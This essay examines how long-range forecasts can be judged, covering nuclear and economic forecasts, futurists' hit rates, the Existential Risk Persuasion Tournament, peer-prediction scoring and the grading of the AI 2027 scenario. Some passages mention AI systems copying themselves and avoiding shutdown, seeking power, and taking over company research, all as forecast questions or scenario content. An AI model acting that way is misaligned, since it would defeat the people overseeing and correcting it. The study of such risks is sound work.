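Iran could easily have become a nuclear power between 2008 and 2022, so Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if it had. The experts' advantage rose slightly, from an effect size of 0.40 to 0.43. When the researchers also counted Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya as having acquired nuclear weapons, everyone's errors grew and the advantage fell to 0.36. Disputed codings of outcomes also made little difference. For instance, counting the border between China and India as changed raised the 25-year error on borders from 0.15 to 0.17 for experts and non-experts alike.

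In 1997 the proliferation experts put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the non-experts put it at 13%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. If someone had, the non-experts would have scored better, with an average Brier score of 0.73 against the experts' 0.85. For the hundred years to 2097, the two groups gave almost the same probability, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group did better up to 2022 does not help in choosing between them.

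The researchers acknowledge the study's weaknesses. The samples were small, the measure of expertise was crude, and forecasters spent about a minute on each country. Forecasters answered on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and were told to round down any probability closer to 0 than to 0.1. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero.

This rounding hardly affects the Brier score. A forecaster who correctly believes 4% but has to answer zero loses only 0.04², or 0.0016, on average. The rounding matters far more under a logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. The penalty for giving zero to an event that happens is infinite, so the researchers changed the zeros to 1% before calculating the score. The study also can't show whether anyone could tell a 4% risk from a 0.1% risk, which a forecaster of rare disasters has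 to do.

The study's significance tests treat each country at each lead time as a separate observation, which gives 126 observations on nuclear status. But the 1988 and 1997 lists share 19 of their 21 entries, and the five nuclear questions that came true concern only three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea each count twice.

The likelihood ratio from the previous section roughly shows how this affects the evidence. It compares a forecaster who gave exactly the experts' 25-year averages with one who gave the non-experts'. Each event multiplies the odds in the expert's favour by 0.72/0.52, and each non-event by 0.91/0.87. Over all 42 questions, with 5 events and 37 non-events, the odds are about 27 to 1. Counting each of the 23 different candidates once leaves 3 events and 20 non-events, and the odds drop to between 6 and 7 to 1. If the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 count as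 one episode, the odds are about 5 to 1. That is still evidence of skill, but a few different decisions in South Asia could have removed much of it.

Sceptics can also object that the questions were easy, since any newspaper reader could have ruled out Sweden. Tetlock and colleagues reply that the experts still did better on the hard cases alone. Their narrowest set of hard cases contains only the three countries that did test, which makes it weak evidence, because a forecaster who said 100% for every country in the world would get a perfect score on it. Their wider sets are more convincing because they penalise false alarms. These sets add Iran and then other states that monitoring agencies were watching in 1997, and the experts kept their advantage there too.

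### Economic forecasts from simple models

Economic statistics go back further than any collection of experts' forecasts. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, used 136 series of about 150 years each, covering ten variables in 7 to 18 countries. They applied six simple models to the first 48 years of each series, and each model produced a range with a 68% chance of containing the average over the next 10, 25 or 50 years. They then moved forward one year at a time, repeating the exercise until the data ran out.

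No single model suited every variable. Some variables, such as economic growth, inflation and share returns, tend to move back toward a long-run average. For these, one of the two best models was *autoregressive*, meaning that each year's value starts from the last and moves part of the way back to the average. Others, such as interest rates and exchange rates, drift without any clear average. The best model for these was a *random walk*, which takes the latest value as its central forecast and widens the range as the lead time grows.

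| Share of outcomes inside the 68% range (median) | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning variables, autoregressive model | 70% | 66% | 54% |
| Returning variables, random walk | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| Drifting variables, autoregressive model | 55% | 40% | 31% |
| Drifting variables, random walk | 70% | 72% | 78% |

The 98% figure means that the ranges were far too wide. At 25 years, the random walk's ranges for returning variables were typically 14 times as wide as those of a model that treats each year as an independent draw. That model's ranges were too narrow and contained only 42% of outcomes.

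Results also varied considerably around the medians. In the middle half of the samples, the random walk's 25-year ranges for drifting variables contained between 39% and 84% of outcomes. Lunsford and West still call the random walk tolerably calibrated, because it did reasonably well on a second test, which covers the whole distribution. At 50 years they found no model that was well calibrated for either kind of variable. The version they published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 2026 reports the same successful models at 10 and 25 years.

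For economic growth, the study had 78 forecasts per country at 25 years, but at most four of them did not overlap. At 50 years, only two did not overlap. Using many countries helps less than it seems to, because a world war or a depression hits most of them together. The study also tested calibration more than foresight. The models use no information about technology or politics, and a well-calibrated range may be too wide to help with a decision. They are mainly useful as baselines. Anyone who offers a 25-year growth forecast with a narrower range should have to explain what information, beyond the record of the past 150 years, justifies it.

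### Old technology forecasts

Researchers who graded collections of published predictions had far more forecasts, but most of the forecasts had no probabilities attached. Mullins took 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 and could check 435 of them. She counted a forecast as a success if the event came within 30% of the lead time on either side of the predicted date, so a 20-year forecast could be off by up to six years. By that rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts succeeded, or 35%.

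The success rate barely changed with lead time. It was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. But the permitted error grew with lead time, from three years for a ten-year forecast to nine years for a 30-year forecast, so the similar rates do not show that longer forecasts were as accurate as shorter ones.

Mullins compared these rates with that of a random guess, which she put at 21%. That figure also depends heavily on the permitted error. It is 1.6% if the year must be exactly right and 60% if the forecast may be off by as much as the whole lead time. A more basic flaw is that her test looked only for methods that were *worse* than guessing. It did not show that any of the seven methods was worse, and she reported that all seven were better. Forecasts from expert panels succeeded only 17% of the time, less often than a random guess. Some of the other methods did do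 better than guessing. Extrapolating numerical trends, for example, succeeded 49% of the time, far more often than luck would explain.

Trend forecasts did better than expert forecasts, but 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single document, a 1964 study by the RAND Corporation. The effect of the method therefore can't be separated from the effect of the people who used it that year. An earlier study by the firm that graded these forecasts, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013), was more favorable to experts. It found that they were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best for predicting when. The differences between subjects are based on more documents. Forecasts about population succeeded 41% of the time and those about the economy 18%.

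Kott and Perconti (2018) gave a more encouraging assessment in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*. They graded forecasts that several authors had made in the 1990s about military technology in 2020, and called the forecasts' accuracy "respectably high". They published two years before the forecasts were due, so some of the grades must have involved a judgement about what 2020 would bring. Their result isn't directly comparable with the 37% that Mullins found for technology, because the two studies chose and graded their forecasts differently. Kott and Perconti warn that continuous assessment will be less useful if researchers' methods can't be compared.

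Albright (2002) graded the 100 technology predictions in Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000*. He judged about 80% of those on computers and communication correct, but fewer than about half of those in every other field. He attributed the difference to steady trends of rising capabilities and falling costs that were already visible in computing in 1967. He may well be right, but he arrived at this explanation after seeing which fields had done well. To test it, someone would have to identify steady trends today and wait to see whether forecasts based on them do better.

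### How the grader changes the hit rate

The most disputed records are those of individual futurists. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether thoughtful people are hopeless at predicting the distant future, as critics of his views on AI had suggested. He asked a consultancy, Arb Research, to grade predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. They were famous for their stories rather than their accuracy, so Karnofsky was not selecting people because they had been right. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and gave each prediction one of three grades: correct, incorrect, and ambiguous or near miss.

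Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* leaves the third group out of its hit rates. The last two columns below show the hit rates with that group counted as misses or as hits.

| Predictions 30 or more years ahead | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without third group | Third group as misses | Third group as hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 56% |
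| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 54% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 39% |

Asimov's hit rate can thus change by 21 points even if the grade for each prediction stays the same. The choice of predictions matters even more. Counting only his predictions about what technology could do raises his hit rate from 44% to 73%. Counting only those that were also difficult and had a definite date raises it to 83%, but that is five correct and one incorrect. Four more were ambiguous or near misses, and counting them as misses lowers the rate to 50%. Heinlein's hit rate falls when only his difficult predictions are counted, to one correct out of 17.

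The grades depend on how the grader interprets each prediction. In 1964, Clarke predicted that people would be able to conduct their business from Tahiti or Bali as well as from London, "perhaps only fifty years from now". Arb marked this correct. Karnofsky takes "business" to mean a business call, but a stricter reader could say that most people still couldn't do all their work from Tahiti. The date is also uncertain, since Karnofsky lists this as a prediction about 2000, but fifty years from 1964 is 2014. Most of the predictions had no clear date, and Arb usually assigned them the average lead time of the same author's dated predictions.

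Harsher critics count near misses as misses, and they refuse to grade claims that something "may well" happen, because no outcome could refute them. (Mullins's rules also exclude "may" and "could".) Graders can score the same list very differently. Admirers of the inventor Ray Kurzweil quote a hit rate of 86% for one list of his predictions, while a strict reading has produced 7%.

Karnofsky concludes that the three writers did about as well as reasonably thoughtful people would be expected to, and that forecasts of advanced AI deserve to be taken at least as seriously because much more work went into them. His critics answer that extra work only helps if the forecaster understands the subject, and that a long report with probabilities may still depend on one guessed number. They also object to using vague old predictions as evidence that precise new ones are reliable.

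The hit rates cannot settle this because, as Karnofsky acknowledges, there is no clear numerical benchmark to compare them with. Arb rated how difficult the predictions were, but its scorers were guessing decades later what had seemed obvious in 1964. The record does contradict the claim that such predictions are always worthless. But the fact that Asimov got about half of his right is no reason to give a new prediction a 50% chance.

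### Where long-range forecasts have done well

Long-range forecasts succeeded mostly where things changed slowly or followed a steady trend, and simple rules also do well there. For example, predicting "no change" in nuclear status over 25 years scored 0.12 (lower is better), less than half the score for always saying 50%.

Skill in one subject was also a poor guide to skill in another. Tetlock's experts answered both sets of questions under the same hurried conditions and on the same scale, but expertise helped with only one set. Someone relying on a 25-year forecast should ask for a track record on that kind of question. Most fields have no such record, and where one exists, it may be based on only three countries or four separate periods.

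These records provide the least evidence about sudden breaks with the past. Forecasters who fit models to 150 years of data assume that the future will vary much as the past did, and the futurists who predicted great upheavals rarely said how likely they were. The closest test is the question about nuclear war. The experts did better on it because they expected less to happen, but a single war would have reversed the result.

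## Judging a forecast before its outcome is known

Anyone acting on a forecast for 2050 must judge it before the outcome is known, and usually without a record of similar forecasts over 25 years. It may still help to know how accurate the same forecasters are on nearer questions, whether early events match what the forecast implies, and how consistent the forecast is, both internally and with other people's forecasts.

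Researchers have tried these checks mostly on estimates of the chance that AI, war or disease will devastate humanity by 2100. Promising to reward accuracy after the event can backfire on such questions. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) gives the example of a manager who asks how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy afterwards. The firm can pay only if it survives, so respondents earn the most by answering zero, whatever they believe.

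### Testing forecasters on nearer questions

The simplest early check is to ask the same people questions with near and distant deadlines. The organisers score the near questions as they come due, then see whether the more accurate participants answered the distant ones differently from the rest.

The largest attempt so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of the 0.38% and 3% estimates of extinction from AI discussed earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on the risks in question. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters then discussed them with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, before the organisers merged the groups so that superforecasters and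 experts could argue with each other. Finally, each merged group saw the other groups' forecasts and arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts at each stage, and most spent dozens of hours on the work. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions due in 2024 and 2030 and, on some questions, for predicting other participants' forecasts.

The discussion changed few minds. In its 2023 announcement of the results, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 (the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years) and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

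By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
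| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying their likelihood ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four resulted from the same advances in language models. If they are counted as a single outcome of average strength, they favour the experts by only about 2.8 to 1.

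The experts' lead also did not extend to other subjects. Both groups expected too much of climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

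Participants did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat "no change", though not the trend. In Tetlock's older study, forecasters clearly beat "no change" at 25 years, but here the deadlines were at most about three years away. Many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that had little time to change.

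The most important result for forecasts about 2100 is that the correlations between accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero. Readers therefore can't use participants' short-run scores to decide whether to believe the high estimates or the low ones.

### What a correlation of zero can hide

One reply is that a real link could be missed with only 38 questions and a narrow range of skill. For example, the true correlation between forecasting skill and estimates of AI risk might be −0.4, with better forecasters tending to be less worried. If only a tenth of the variation in scores reflects lasting skill and the rest is luck, the observed correlation would be about −0.13, which is −0.4 times the square root of a tenth. With 169 participants, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so the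 link would probably go unnoticed.

The assumption that skill accounts for a tenth of the variation is only an illustration, but the true share may well be small. Some of the 38 questions shared causes, as the four on AI did, so together they amounted to fewer than 38 independent questions. The participants were also unusually good forecasters, so they probably differed less in skill than a broader group would. A study of only professional basketball players could similarly understate how much height matters in the game.

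The reply is sound, but it supports neither side, because the hidden link could run in either direction. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that several forecasters with outstanding records in a different contest gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader acknowledged that these were a few cases from overlapping communities.

A larger difficulty is that the participants most and least concerned about AI disagreed about 2100 but gave surprisingly similar forecasts on 45 shorter-run indicators. When two people make the same forecast, its outcome cannot show which of them has better judgment. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk were extreme in their long-range forecasts but not in their short-range ones. They suggest that people look for confirming evidence more freely when they are less likely to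 get embarrassing feedback. That may be so, but the pattern could also arise without this bias, because someone who thinks the danger will begin with systems far more capable than those of 2022 had no reason to predict an unusual 2024.

The comparison between groups also depends on who took part. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement takes a strong interest in these risks, and 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' forecasts may therefore differ from those of their professions as a whole.

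More questions will be resolved in 2030, including some on which the groups differed. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99/0.91).

### Looking for events that would change minds

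An early outcome is more useful if forecasters agree beforehand that it bears on the distant one. Such *early indicators* are hard to find, and *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) calls proxies for long-run outcomes "elusive".

In April and May 2023, 22 people spent eight weeks reading, arguing and proposing questions for a Forecasting Research Institute study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They were looking for questions, mostly due to be answered by 2030, whose answers would change their estimates of the risk that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Eleven participants were sceptical of that risk, and nine of these were superforecasters. The other eleven were concerned experts, whom the organisers found through the effective altruism community and staff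 at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk was getting after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem.

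One of the best indicators was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said that demonstrations would change their views, while its absence would reassure the concerned group, because years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing. Yet based on the participants' own estimates, the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

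The groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants cared most about progress in making AI systems do what people intend, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Neither group learned much from questions about near-term economic effects or many of the questions about AI capabilities. So even if a scenario with dated predictions, such as AI 2027, scored well on such questions, that would do little to settle the dispute about catastrophe.

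Much of the disagreement was about a later period. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, of a severe harm from AI over the next thousand years. If they differ mostly on timing, events before 2030 can reveal only a small part of the disagreement.

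### How informative an indicator must be

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how strong an indicator would have to be. As in the comparison of Ann and Bob, observing an event multiplies the odds, in this case the odds of a catastrophe, by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the chance of the event if a catastrophe is coming, divided by its chance if one is not.

The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a sceptic whose initial estimate is 1%. She thinks an indicator has a 20% chance of occurring. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 0.41%.

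- Odds before: 0.01/0.99 = 0.0101
- Odds if the event occurs: 0.0337/0.9663 = 0.0349
- Likelihood ratio: 0.0349/0.0101 ≈ 3.45

These numbers imply that she expects the event in about 67% of the futures that lead to catastrophe and 20% of the others. The weighted average of her two conditional estimates, 0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41%, is 1%, which matches her current estimate. If the average were higher or lower, she ought to change her current estimate today.

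An indicator like this was fairly good by the standards of the study, but it leaves the sceptic far below the concerned group. Moving the median sceptic from 0.12% to 20% would take her odds from 0.0012 to 0.25, which requires a likelihood ratio of about 208. Even an event that was certain to precede a catastrophe would need a less than 0.5% chance of happening if no catastrophe followed. So only events that she now considers almost impossible, with a probability of at most 0.6% (0.12/20), could bring her to 20%.

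Several weaker indicators could together have a large effect. Four independent events, each with a ratio of 3.45, would raise the median sceptic's estimate to about 15%, and a fifth would raise it to 37%. But signs of dangerous AI would tend to appear together, and the institute did not ask participants how strongly the indicators were correlated, so nobody knows how much five of them would raise her estimate.

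A concerned participant would move in the other direction, from 20% to 0.12%, only after seeing evidence roughly 208 times as likely in a safe future as in a catastrophic one, and an uneventful 2030 is much weaker evidence than that.

All these calculations depend on what participants said they would believe, and their actual reactions may differ. One highly informative indicator for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds. The institute thinks this is probably because people would assume that peers they trust had learned something new. But if everyone waits for the others, a whole group could stay wrong, or it could change its mind without much evidence. In 2030 the institute will be able to compare the changes participants predicted with the changes they made.

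### Scoring forecasters against each other

If no outcome is available, organisers can pay forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts, as *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed.

1. Recruit forecasters with good records and divide them into two groups that cannot communicate.
2. Ask everyone the same question, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century.
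3. Calculate each group's median answer.
4. Pay each forecaster more the closer she came to the *other* group's median.

A forecaster who expects the other group to look hard for the truth should do the same, because her best estimate of the truth is also her best guess at their answer. But forecasters can also win by agreeing on a less careful answer. Suppose three forecasters receive a prize only if all their answers match. They could all answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they expect to agree on one of these numbers, none of them gains by changing her answer.

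If everyone knows that at least one forecaster always works hard, the lazy agreements break down because the others have to work hard to match her. This assumes that hard work leads everyone to the same answer, which is often untrue for long-range questions.

A forecaster may also expect the other group to be biased and copy that bias, or may coordinate with a friend in that group. She may also leave out something only she knows. The proposed remedy for this last problem is large groups. If each of 50 people in the other group has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large groups help more with an obscure article than with an unpopular idea, which all 50 may find and reject.

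To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people in early June 2021 to predict ten quantities for 30 June, such as temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They told one group that prizes would go to the most accurate forecasters by Brier score, and another that prizes would go to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win prizes only by lottery. The table shows median errors relative to the control group's average, so lower is better.

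| Incentive | Error of the central forecast | Error over the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes (Brier score) | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring against outcomes on the central forecasts and slightly worse on the second measure, though still better than the lottery. This is good evidence that people will make an effort to match a respected panel. But Lehmann points out that participants were predicting the forecasts of superforecasters, whom they may have trusted to be close to the truth, rather than those of a second group like their own. It is unclear whether two equally skilled groups would behave the same way. The outcomes were also less than four weeks away, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the method would work for forecasts 25 years ahead.

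### How agreement can reward a shared error

A second study used two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters. In the summer of 2020, they estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how many fewer would die under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies, such as a mask mandate. The teams did not communicate with each other, but they ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83.

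Only the forecast of deaths without any new policy could be checked against an outcome. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was about 379,000. For 2021, the forecasters expected about 110,000, and the country passed 316,000 before the end of September. The actual 2020 figure was near the 75th percentile of their forecasts, so that miss was not severe. But the exercise produced a large error even though its organisers took the agreement between teams as a sign of stable forecasts.

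Scoring forecasts by their agreement can't correct an error they share. Suppose two teams rely on the same epidemiological models and so share an error *c*, while each also has a separate error, *a* or *b*.

- Team A's forecast = truth + *c* + *a*
- Team B's forecast = truth + *c* + *b*
- Difference = *a* − *b*

The reward depends only on the difference, and the shared error *c* cancels out of it. The teams therefore have a reason to reduce *a* and *b* but not *c*. A forecaster who discovered the shared error would lose money by correcting it if the others did not. The mathematical model that Karger and colleagues use to justify the method assumes that each forecaster receives independent information centred on the truth, which amounts to assuming that *c* is zero.

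Later research partly supported the rankings. The teams ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people second to last, and a study of European regions also found that restrictions on large gatherings did little. But the teams rated a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, while several later analyses found only weak evidence for such orders. This comparison is uncertain because the teams had considered a stricter order than most American states imposed.

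Reciprocal scoring belongs to a family of methods called *peer prediction*, which reward people for how well their answers predict the answers of others. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 ways of rewarding honest answers that nobody can verify, and found the evidence too sparse and weak to recommend them yet. When the reward is for matching, respondents do best by guessing what most people will say. For example, someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a photograph is rewarded more for answering "lynx" if the others won't know the species. In one experiment, people playing a repeated peer-prediction game soon coordinated on untruthful answers that paid better. People who received a flat fee were more honest.

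Newer work has not removed this weakness. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that honesty is only one of many stable outcomes of peer prediction, and that uninformative outcomes can earn rewards at least as high. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to long answers written by language models. The researchers kept the correct answers out of the scoring and used them only afterwards to check whether the method worked. This is a sensible test, but it requires questions with known answers, and a method that works on mathematics problems may still fail on forecasts when all the models share a mistaken view of 2050.

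The 2022 tournament also scored participants on how well they predicted each other's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found that those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This is weak evidence for the low estimates, because people tend to assume that others think as they do, so those with common views will predict the group well whether or not the group is right. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated how high other participants' forecasts would be. That error is a reason to doubt their judgement of people, but only indirect evidence about their judgement of AI.

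### Testing whether forecasts fit together

A *coherence test* checks a forecaster's own probabilities for contradictions. For example, the chance that something happens by 2050 cannot be lower than the chance that it happens by 2030, and the chance of extinction cannot exceed the chance of a catastrophe that includes it. The test takes little time or money and requires neither outcomes nor a second group.

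Risks over different periods must also fit together. If an event has a constant chance *f* of happening in each year, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*.

A constant risk of 1% a year compounds to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%, over a century. A forecaster who gives 1% a year and 10% for the century therefore contradicts herself, unless she expects the annual risk to fall steeply. A constant annual risk would have to be only about 0.1% to give 10% over the century.

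Clancy lists the tournament's median forecasts for a pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years. The last three columns below show these forecasts as the average annual risk in each period, counting from the end of 2022.

| Pathogen and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Per year to 2030 | Per year 2031–2050 | Per year 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered, superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
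| Engineered, experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% | 0.15% | 0.36% | 0.05% |
| Natural, superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| Natural, experts | 1% | 5% | 8.14% | 0.13% | 0.21% | 0.07% |

No row contains a contradiction, but the experts' forecasts for engineered pathogens need explaining. Their annual risk falls to about a seventh of its earlier level after 2050 and ends up almost equal to the superforecasters'. At the earlier rate, their figure for 2100 would have been about 23%. They may expect good defences by mid-century, or they may have been reluctant to give a number for 2100 much larger than their 8% for 2050. A checker could ask them which it was. It is better to check each person's answers than the medians, because the medians for different dates may come from different people and can look odd together even if everyone is consistent.

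Wording can cause more serious failures. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when asked for percentages. At least one of the two sets of answers can't reflect a stable belief. An employee of the institute, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants because they were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the risks. Nobody had tested this, so surveys about very small risks should ask for estimates in both formats.

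Forecasts must pass such tests to be accurate, but inaccurate forecasts can pass them too. A person who says 1% a year and 63.4% a century is coherent, and so is one who says 0.01% a year and 1% a century, but they can't both be right. In Clancy's calculations, the annual risk of extinction from new biotechnology is 140 times as high with the experts' forecasts as with the superforecasters'. The case for speeding up science depends partly on which group is closer, and a coherence test can't show that.

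### Hiding history from the forecaster

Researchers can test a forecaster on historical events from decades after the forecast date if the forecaster doesn't know what happened. People already know how the twentieth century turned out, but researchers can train a language model only on text written before a chosen date and then ask it about later events.

Ordinary language models are unsuitable for testing forecasts on past events. As *DatedGPT* (2026) points out, a model that "predicts" the stock market crash of 2008 may have been trained on text about the crash. The paper presents twelve small models trained from scratch, each on text up to the end of a different year from 2013 to 2024.

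*NoLBERT Calls It* (Vatsal, 2026) shows how testing models on data they have already read can mislead. The paper compares models that predict which words executives will say on calls presenting their company's results. One model was trained on text from 1976 to 1995 and then on company calls up to 2023. On 70,231 betting contracts about calls in 2025 and 2026, it was about as accurate as models trained on modern text. But tests on years the models had already read overstated the performance of one rival, FinBERT-Calls, 5.5 times as much as that of the first model, giving FinBERT-Calls a false advantage.

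Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model on English text from before 1931 and measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to it. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, did the same with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and a model whose training text ends at 1913. Later events were also more surprising to their model, while a modern model's surprise was about the same for the whole period.

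These results mainly show that the models contain less information about the years after their cutoff, but they are not yet evidence of any skill at forecasting. A model with a 1930 cutoff may assign a low probability to a description of a space flight because the words are unfamiliar, even if it would have given space travel a fair chance. Testing foresight would require asking the model for probabilities on precise questions and comparing its scores with a baseline such as "no change".

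Later information can also leak into the training text. Levine and colleagues found that their model had learned some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations, because old books can be misdated or include modern introductions. A single leaked fact could be mistaken for foresight. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on English-language texts from 1831 to 1930 and found that none represented the period in a fully persuasive way. A poor forecast from such a model might show only that it represented 1930 poorly.

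Better models would not fix the shortage of separate periods described earlier. A series of models with cutoffs in 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000 would provide only five separate 25-year tests, no matter how many questions each model answered.

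## Grading a dated AI scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story about an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its programming and then its research during 2027, and far surpass people by the end of that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it on 3 April 2025. They wrote that their goal was predictive accuracy, and that they tried to be concrete because claims about the future are often frustratingly vague. The story gives many dates and numbers that can be checked against outcomes, and its authors and several outsiders have since graded it.

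For mid-2025, the scenario described AI agents that could order a burrito but that few people used, and programming agents that sometimes saved their users days of work. It forecast a top score of 85% by then on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real programming problems. It also forecast that the leading company's annualised revenue (its current rate of income, projected over a year) would reach $18 billion in 2025 and $55 billion in 2026.

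*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an early outside check, found that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, and put reality "weeks, not months" behind the scenario. A reader replied that August was only about four months after publication. If four months of predicted progress took five, progress was happening at 80% of the predicted speed, which sounds much less impressive than a delay of a few weeks. The check was also lenient about SWE-bench, where the best score at the end of December was still only 80.9%, according to the research group Epoch AI.

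### A pace for each measure

The AI Futures Project, which later published the recommended plan AI 2040, graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). Its method is to write a detailed path, wait, and check whether events are roughly following it. If they are, the group estimates how fast events are moving along the path and adjusts its forecast to match.

The speed estimate is a *pace multiplier* for each measure. A value of 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so its pace was two divided by six, or about 0.33. On SWE-bench, the authors predicted that the best score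 would rise 13 points by mid-2025, from 72% to 85%. It rose 2.5 points, a pace of about 0.19 if every point counts equally.

Other measures did better. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than predicted, and growth in computing power was mostly on pace. Overall, the authors estimated that quantitative progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace.

They also judged most of their qualitative descriptions to be on pace, but those judgments are weaker evidence. They admitted that one long passage, about the written rules that companies train their models to follow, was already true when they published it. They had imagined OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind, and now put the real gap at zero to two months. A reader objected that the companies led in different areas, so it was unclear which was ahead.

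### How the grader's choices move the result

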